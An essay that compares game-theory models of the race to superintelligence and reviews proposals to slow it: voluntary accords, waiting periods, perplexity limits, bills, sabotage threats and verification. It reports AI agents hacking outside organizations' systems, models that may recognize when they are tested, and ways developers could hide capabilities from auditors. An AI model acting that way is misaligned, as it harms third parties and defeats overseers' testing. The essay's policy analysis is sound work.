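In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, and races only for fear that the other will.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, shows how holding back can be in a rival's own interest or against it in the same contest. If nobody builds a superintelligence, nothing changes and each side gets a payoff of 0. A side that builds one may lose control of it, which is a disaster for both. If it keeps control, it wins and the other side loses. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

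Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and a disaster −90. The tables show what one side can expect from each choice. In the first, the risk of disaster is 5%.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −14 |
| Race | 5 | −4.5 |

In the second, it is 20%.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −26 |
| Race | −10 | −18 |

At 5%, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both sides race and get −4.5, when they could have had 0 by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, racing is better only if the rival races. There are then two Nash equilibria, one where both sides race and one where both hold back, and both sides prefer the second.

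The game changes from one to the other when racing alone stops being better than nobody racing. If winning has a value of *W* and a disaster has a value of −*D*, this happens when the risk of disaster reaches *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is 10% here. The threshold would be 50% if a disaster were as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it were 99 times as bad.

This formula does not include how bad it would be to lose to the rival, so fear of a rival's victory, however strong, is no reason to race against a rival that is holding back. But that fear does raise how confident a side must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. In the second table, a side should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do so. If losing were worth −40, that threshold would rise to 67%.

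One reader of the post doubted that people in power think the harm of a disaster far outweighs the benefit of winning. A leader who would otherwise die of old age might hope that a superintelligence would let them live almost forever. But according to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more.

Some of the builders state preferences that fit a trust dilemma. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Neither answer committed the speaker to anything, and an executive who meant to race regardless might have said the same.

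### The Manhattan trap

Supporters of a race to superintelligence believe that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that if these beliefs are true, the race is extremely dangerous even for the country that is ahead.

Racing could start a war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before the machine is finished. The leading country is safe from this only if its rival doesn't understand what is at stake, doesn't know about the project or expects to win. A rival that doesn't understand the stakes isn't racing, so there is no need to race against it. The project is unlikely to stay secret, because it would need a huge amount of electricity, equipment and staff. If the rival expects to win, the race is so close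 that the leader has no time to spare for safety. Better security would stop spies from stealing the work and erasing the lead, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack.

The country could also lose control of the machine, and a machine able to defeat any army could defeat the country's own. Katzke and Futerman, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, expect that progress fast enough to produce such an advantage would make losing control more likely.

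If the machine does obey, its controllers could use it in their own country. An American project that hurried, worked in secret and allowed no public debate could end the democracy it was meant to defend.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma because the dangers grow with the prize. As printed, however, their payoff table makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does, presumably because two entries were swapped. With the entries swapped back, joint restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a joint race 1 and holding back alone 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

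They infer that inspections could be far from perfect and still work, because the confidence a country needs in its rival falls as the gap between joint restraint and a joint race widens, but a wider gap doesn't always have that effect. In the 20% table above, raising the harm from losing from 10 to 40 widens the gap from 18 to 30, yet the confidence needed rises from 44% to 67%. Greater fear of the machine lowers the confidence needed, but greater fear of the rival, which American officials mostly talk about, raises it.

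Katzke and Futerman expected that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI. That looks less likely now that the companies selling the strongest models also use them to build the next ones.

Their argument does not show that a country should hold back alone. They describe a government that sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own machine, and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if it holds back. If the government considers a rival's machine as bad as an uncontrolled one, it will build its own, because that is the smaller risk.

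*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reaches a similar result with a much simpler model. Two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated program, and exactly one ends up with AGI. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks, both are likely to accelerate. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

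### Four outcomes for two unequal countries

These models treat the two sides as equals. Roussel and colleagues let one be ahead. Each country either races, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which brings none. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
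- The cost of losing control, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe win.
- Technical uncertainty, σ, makes it harder to predict who will win.

If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*. If there is one, both get −*C*. If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A country that races while the other pauses adds 0.15 to its capability.

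Let *Q* be a country's chance of losing if both make the same choice. It should pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *Q* − 1

and it should pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × *Q* − 1

Together, the two countries' thresholds produce four possible outcomes. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table shows the values of *C* that lead to each outcome when *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

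| Leader's head start | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A small lead makes a race harder to avoid than no lead. With a gap of 0.1, the laggard has a 27% chance of winning if both pause and a 62% chance if it races alone, so it will hold back only if it fears catastrophe very strongly. With a larger gap of 0.2, the leader still wins 62% of the time if it pauses while the laggard races, and it may prefer this to adding to the danger by racing too. In that case, the laggard takes advantage of the leader's caution by racing.

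Besides a greater fear of catastrophe, two changes make a pause easier. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, equally matched countries can agree to pause once *C* reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. If σ doubles to 0.2, that threshold falls to 0.8 and the one for Safe Harmony falls from 8.9 to 2.2. This is because a sprint achieves less when luck matters more. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether a superintelligence is possible. But somebody always wins in their formulas, so σ measures how much luck matters, as decisiveness does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' version of the Armstrong model.

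After both countries "pause" in this model, one of them still builds a superintelligence, with no risk at all. A real moratorium would require governments to give up the prize for years, perhaps for good. Suppose that a joint pause meant no machine, that each country valued this outcome at a quarter of a safe win, and that a country racing alone was sure to finish first. With no gap between them, the two countries would then agree to pause only if *C* was at least 4, rather than 1.6.

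### Where the 15% comes from

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys. In the AI Impacts survey, the medians were 5% and 10%, and between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In an older survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. The 15% figure falls between these estimates but isn't calculated from them. The surveys also asked about the future of AI in general, whereas the model requires the extra risk from racing instead of pausing, which could be much smaller if a careful builder might fail too.

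In the formulas, the 15% risk also determines how much speed a racer gains. For two equal countries, doubling it to 30% lowers the *C* needed for a joint pause from 1.6 to 0.6, but raises the *C* at which a country would pause alone from 8.9 to 21.3. If the risk doubles and the gain in speed stays the same, the thresholds fall to 0.3 and 3.1. So greater danger makes restraint easier in this model unless the more dangerous methods are also faster. They may well be, but surveys of researchers can't show whether they are.

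### Keeping pace with safety research

The countries in these models choose once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September 2026, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, from 0 (a full stop) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed *g*, less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and this risk may grow as that firm gets further above the threshold.

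A firm's profits rise at a rate α with its own capability and fall at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, there are three cases:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms on the threshold will not pace themselves for good, and racing is an equilibrium.
- If it is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
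- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium, and a policy of always racing is not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing raises a firm's own profits by 60% a year and lowers its rival's by 40%, and that safety research advances at half of full speed. Two firms that race each other then gain 10 percentage points more profit growth a year than two that keep pace with safety research, so a hazard below 10% a year won't stop them. The second cutoff is 30% a year, the extra growth a firm gets from racing when its rival races regardless. Above that, a firm that is ahead would rather slow down for a while, even though its rival will use the time to catch up. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it. At three-quarters of full speed, they would be 5% and 15%.

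Pacing requires the leader to give up its lead. The leader advances only as fast as safety does while its rival races to catch up, and from then on both keep to the threshold. In the middle case, this is worth doing only if the rival will slow down once it catches up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety.

The firms may already be above the threshold. If they are also level with each other, they have to stop completely until safety catches up, earning no new growth and still facing the hazard. With a hazard of 20% a year, a discount rate of 25% and the other numbers above, both stop only if the wait is shorter than about two years, and otherwise they keep racing. Nobody knows where today's companies stand relative to such a threshold, or whether a single threshold exists. As in Gan's model, the danger depends on how far safety research has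 come, but here the firms' choices can't speed up that research.

### Hidden models and doubtful rivals

A second version of the game in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag between building an AI model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag before its rival can respond. Pacing still fails if the hazard is low and can survive any lag if the hazard is high enough. In between, it survives only if the lag is short. With the numbers above and a hazard of 12% a year, pacing breaks down if models stay hidden for more than eight months. At 20%, it breaks down only if they stay hidden for more than three and a half years. Outside evaluators working inside companies, like METR's at Anthropic, could therefore make restraint easier by shortening the time models stay hidden, even if they never found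 a dangerous one.

In this version, it is also an equilibrium for both firms to race, whatever the level of risk. If the two firms are tied and one races, the other would lose profits by slowing down and wouldn't reduce the danger, which depends on whichever firm is further ahead.

The earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, considers what happens if each firm suspects that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. Stopping is permanent in this model, and when analyzing trust, Fudenberg and Koh assume the danger is high enough that each firm would stop at once if the other did. If the firms have little trust that their rivals are not fanatics, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With middling trust, they may stop immediately or race to the end, and with high trust, two rational firms almost never race forever. Faster detection can make things worse when trust is middling. A firm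 that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and see, and if both wait, neither stops, though very fast detection removes this problem.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to the opposite conclusion about danger. In this paper, first posted in December 2025, a larger catastrophe does nothing to restrain a race. The first country to deploy AGI, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability π the machine is safe and has a value *V*, of which the other country, the follower, gets a share *S*. Otherwise both suffer a loss *D*. Their expected payoffs are

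Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A country decides whether to deploy first by comparing its expected payoffs from doing so and from not doing so. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose the machine is 80% likely to be safe. A safe machine is worth 100 to the leader and nothing to the follower, a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000 for each, and the leader loses another 10 by deploying the machine. The leader's expected payoff is −130 and the follower's is −200, so each country would rather lead, even though the leader expects a loss. Tan calls the range of values of a safe machine for which this is true the suicide region. Here it runs from 12.5 to 262.5. If a catastrophe were a loss of 2,000, the range would extend to 512.5, so a greater danger produces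 more cases in which countries rush to deploy despite expecting a loss.

What Tan leaves out is a payoff for both countries holding back. If they get 0 for that and have an even chance of leading when both race, the example looks like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −200 |
| Race | −130 | −165 |

This is a trust dilemma. In the suicide region, leading is better than following but still yields less than 0, so two countries that could get 0 by both holding back would always prefer to do so. When a larger catastrophe widens the region, it also widens the range of cases in which joint restraint is an equilibrium. Tan and the optimists are largely describing the same situations, but Tan considers only the case where the rival races.

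Abraham and colleagues study countries that have yet to choose, whereas Tan deliberately studies a race already underway, in which each country assumes the other is accelerating. That assumption may be accurate today, but it partly builds in the pessimistic conclusion. A country that has been racing can still stop if it sees its rival stop, as the firms in *Racing to Ruin* do when they can observe each other perfectly.

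Tan finds that builders who think they are more careful than their rivals have an extra reason to deploy first. If a country believes its own machine is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, deploying first seems to cut the expected loss by 100, a gain Tan calls the "saviour premium". In the example, this exceeds the cost of deployment, so the country would deploy even a worthless machine to prevent its rival from deploying first. The premium grows with the size of the feared catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AI have the strongest reason to hurry. If each side thinks it is the more careful one, both see a premium in deploying first, though at least one of them is wrong.

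Tan proposes changing the payoffs. If the follower received about 49% of the prize in the original example, neither country would deploy until the machine's value justified the risk to both. Roussel and colleagues find something similar when the winner's advantage falls. Alternatively, Tan would have the leader post a deposit of twice the cost of the catastrophe and forfeit it if it deployed without a safety certificate. Tan admits nobody could pay that much, but expects smaller deposits to help a little.

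The table shows how these assumptions lead to different answers.

| | If both hold back | What the rival does | Effect of greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Manhattan Trap* | Nobody builds the machine | Holds back if it trusts the other side | Joint restraint becomes more attractive |
| Abraham and colleagues | One country still builds AGI, with less risk | Chooses at the same time | Cooperation becomes more stable |
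| Roussel and colleagues | One country still wins, with no risk | Chooses at the same time | A joint pause becomes possible, then certain |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Both advance as fast as safety does | Watches and responds | Pacing becomes possible |
| Tan | Not considered | Races | None on the decision to race |

### Whose estimate of the risk counts?

Rivals can act only on the risk they perceive, but what happens afterwards depends on the actual risk. Two governments that think the danger is 5% will race even if it is 50%, and two that think it is 50% may hold back from building something fairly safe.

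Both countries will hold back only if both are worried enough. Suppose one country thinks the risk is 5% and the other thinks it is 20%, with the payoffs in the first two tables. The first country races whatever its rival does. The second would like both to hold back, but if it knows the first country's estimate, it expects −26 from holding back and −18 from racing, so it races too. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both countries see the risks and benefits alike. They argue that cooperation requires common knowledge of the dangers, meaning that each side knows the risks, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

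Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm of losing control is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes for AI safety. This is fairly weak evidence about the people who would decide whether to hold back. Most of it comes from the United States and its allies, and public worry doesn't show how a president weighs a catastrophe against a Chinese victory. President Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, in January 2025.

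A country also can't easily persuade its rival just by saying that AI is dangerous, because it would gain if the rival believed this and slowed down. Global Times read Amodei's proposal this way. An accident that both sides can see may be more convincing. Tan predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, and might even speed it up by increasing the saviour premium. In the other models, it could help by making both sides more worried and showing each that the other has seen the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down after their agents broke into other organizations' systems, which fits those models better, although a few weeks' delay is much less than a joint pause. Rivals may also draw different lessons from the same accident. In China, *Qiushi*'s website took the Hugging Face attack as proof of American negligence.

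Even people who know the exact risk may not act on it. In Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race, players responded more clearly to their opponent's last move than to the stated risk, though each player's choices endangered only their own earnings. The researchers also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. When the maximum risk was low, players who always took the risk did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with a risky move and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to start with a safe move and then copy. The experimental data fitted a much noisier version of the simulation, so real people follow such rules only loosely. Still, two players who copy each other will stay careful if both start that way, and a rival that can see a careful first move may learn more from it than from another estimate of the risk.

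## What has been tried to slow the race?

As of early December 2026, no government or group of companies has adopted a binding limit on how fast AI may advance. Proposals range from outside audits to prison sentences and sabotage, but the leading AI companies have jointly signed only the mildest ones.

### Promises without a speed limit

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way for companies and governments to slow or pause frontier AI together. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz. Less than two months later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios, the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

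The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing down later, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

On September 29, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of checks the companies promised. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring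 that problems are fixed.

The accord sets no limit on speed or capability and no penalty for breaking it. It also names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard). The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

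The board committee may turn out to be the most useful part. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A safety team that reports only to executives can't do much when they dismiss its warnings. Reporting to independent directors as well might help, if the directors are willing to overrule the executives.

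Two weeks before the accord, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked for much more, urging the Senate in a letter published by ARI (2026) to let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. The White House has since told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by December 31.

The same administration opposes a slowdown but has held models back. In the summer it used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan says it did this with few rules and little transparency. These actions delayed the use of finished models but did not stop anyone from building the next ones.

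### A waiting period between generations

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Every frontier developer would admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, mainly China. A column in The New Indian Express describes four levels for such agreements, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

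On the second step, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within two days, but none of them named a rate. Musk's endorsement was "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. On the third, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

In November, Amodei outlined a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, and a government agency could extend it. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

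The comparison is good because a fixed wait slows fast progress much more than slow progress. The table shows how many times longer each generation takes if a company can't start on the next model until the wait is over.

| Time needed to build a generation | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 30 days | 1.5 | 4 |
| 7 days | 3 | 14 |

These figures overstate the effect, since a company could keep doing research with its previous model during the wait. The wait also limits how often capability can jump, but not how far each time.

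In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, compared with about 18 months for six 90-day waits. Häggström wants developers to stop altogether, and compares Amodei's plan to driving slightly slower through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

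### A limit on capability

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits on how capable models become. The limits would apply regardless of date and be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A model predicts text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its average loss over *N* tokens is

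*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and its perplexity is e^*L*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower numbers mean better predictions. Developers measure this after pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks new abilities may appear at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they would be. That range is an extrapolation, not the limit he proposes.

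Developers would stay below the limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to today's tools for reading a model's chain of thought. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he has not said exactly what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond people's control if it were vastly beyond their understanding, so such a limit should rise only as safeguards and human abilities improve.

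In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own loss figures. His main objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The table combines OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's general capability scores, as given in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

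| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so the same kind of limit would be more restrictive now.

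Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning environments helped cause some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Anthropic's models with more pretraining also score better on an automated test for misalignment, though they may recognize more often that they are being tested. Kaplan would rather track several things together, including capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

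*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), by Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, describes one way to cheat a perplexity limit. A model that never produced the letter Z would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick at once, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also share Bostrom's worry about overhang, the unused progress that builds up behind a limit. If unused discoveries would have doubled capability every four months, lifting a limit after one year could make capability jump eightfold.

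They favor the proposal anyway, because an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and because amending a flawed standard is easier than creating one from scratch. But they also think it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on perplexity would come too late unless developers also restricted training after pretraining.

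### Laws and prohibitions

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would give the US government power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

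The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that includes a real speed limit. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the whole takeoff lasts at full speed in the scenario Gan modeled.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and halt work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Some offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that the bill calls for international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence. The bill can't compel those countries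 to sign. The House and Senate versions both remain in committee.

The idea of banning the development of superintelligence gained prominence in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call for a ban. The signers wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

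The institute also polled 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable, while only 5% favored fast, unregulated development. The 64% combines supporters of a conditional ban with supporters of a permanent one, and the institute was campaigning for a prohibition at the time. But more recent polls have found similar views. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

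*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a November NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and, in a full House, 290 representatives, so supporters of a strong bill would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted for it.

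### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of restraint that needs no agreement. A country that saw a rival making a bid for sole control of superintelligence would sabotage the project. It might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. Each country would expect this and so would not make such a bid. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction", and think the great powers are already roughly in this position. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments build data centers away from cities and spell out how they would escalate.

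The threat of sabotage limits only a bid for dominance, and it is unclear what counts as one. A nuclear attack is easy to recognize, but every frontier developer now uses AI to improve AI. The threat also works only if projects stay easy to penetrate, whereas people who fear theft or misuse want them to be secure. And sabotage may not achieve much once the important discoveries are made, because a developer whose chips are destroyed can keep copies of its model elsewhere, and its researchers will remember their methods. A government that doubts it could delay its rival for long may give up on sabotage and race, or strike much harder.

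### What outsiders can check

Arms-control treaties have mostly restricted weapons and activities that the other parties could observe. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where others could detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests because small ones were hard to tell from earthquakes. In 1972 the first SALT agreement froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, which satellites could count, and both sides promised not to obstruct the satellites. Both then put more warheads on each missile. A limit on pretraining AI models could similarly push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

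Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, takes the US-Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) as a model for limiting the rate of AI self-improvement. The New Indian Express objects that this rate "cannot be counted from anywhere". Satellite photographs of a data center don't show what its chips are doing, and in June Anthropic itself called training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check what AI chips have been used to train. The chips would regularly save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a record of the training run that explained each snapshot. The inspectors could repeat parts of the run to check the record. If a fraction *f* of the chips is used to break the rules and inspectors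 check *n* chips at random, they find at least one of these with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 1% of the chips are used this way, 300 checks give about a 95% chance. The scheme also requires governments to track chip sales, since inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 review by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, concluded that countries could eventually verify rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. It described six largely independent ways to do this. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. But some of the technology did not exist yet or had not been tested against a determined cheat.

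These methods are best at finding large training runs, and powerful models may no longer need very large ones. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. If a chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a company with a million chips could do 10²⁶ operations in about four months using 10,000 of them, or 1%.

Evaluators inside a company can see much more. METR's staff examined AI's contribution to research at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with access to internal data on training, computing and unreleased models. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's report on uncutnews.ch. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment. Both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were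 also very unsure how the evidence fitted together, even though they could see the data, which is a bigger worry for anyone who wants to limit the rate of progress.

A waiting period seems easier to check than a rate, because an evaluator can look up when a model finished training and who used it afterwards. It still matters who employs the evaluator. The New Indian Express points out that bank examiners work for the supervisor, not the bank. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would be closer to that arrangement than evaluators the companies choose.

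Verification can also improve after a treaty is signed. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1986 American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site with Soviet permission. Data center inspectors would need similar permission from governments that still regarded each other as rivals.

### Would the leading companies write the rules?

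The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. AI companies have accused one another of this. According to a column in The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and xAI called Trump in August 2026 and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three developers. The column replies that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, and that companies don't usually capture a government that is punishing them.

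A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress adds support to the charge. It would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a short list of causes. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. The draft would also override some state laws. According to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), it would arguably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now.

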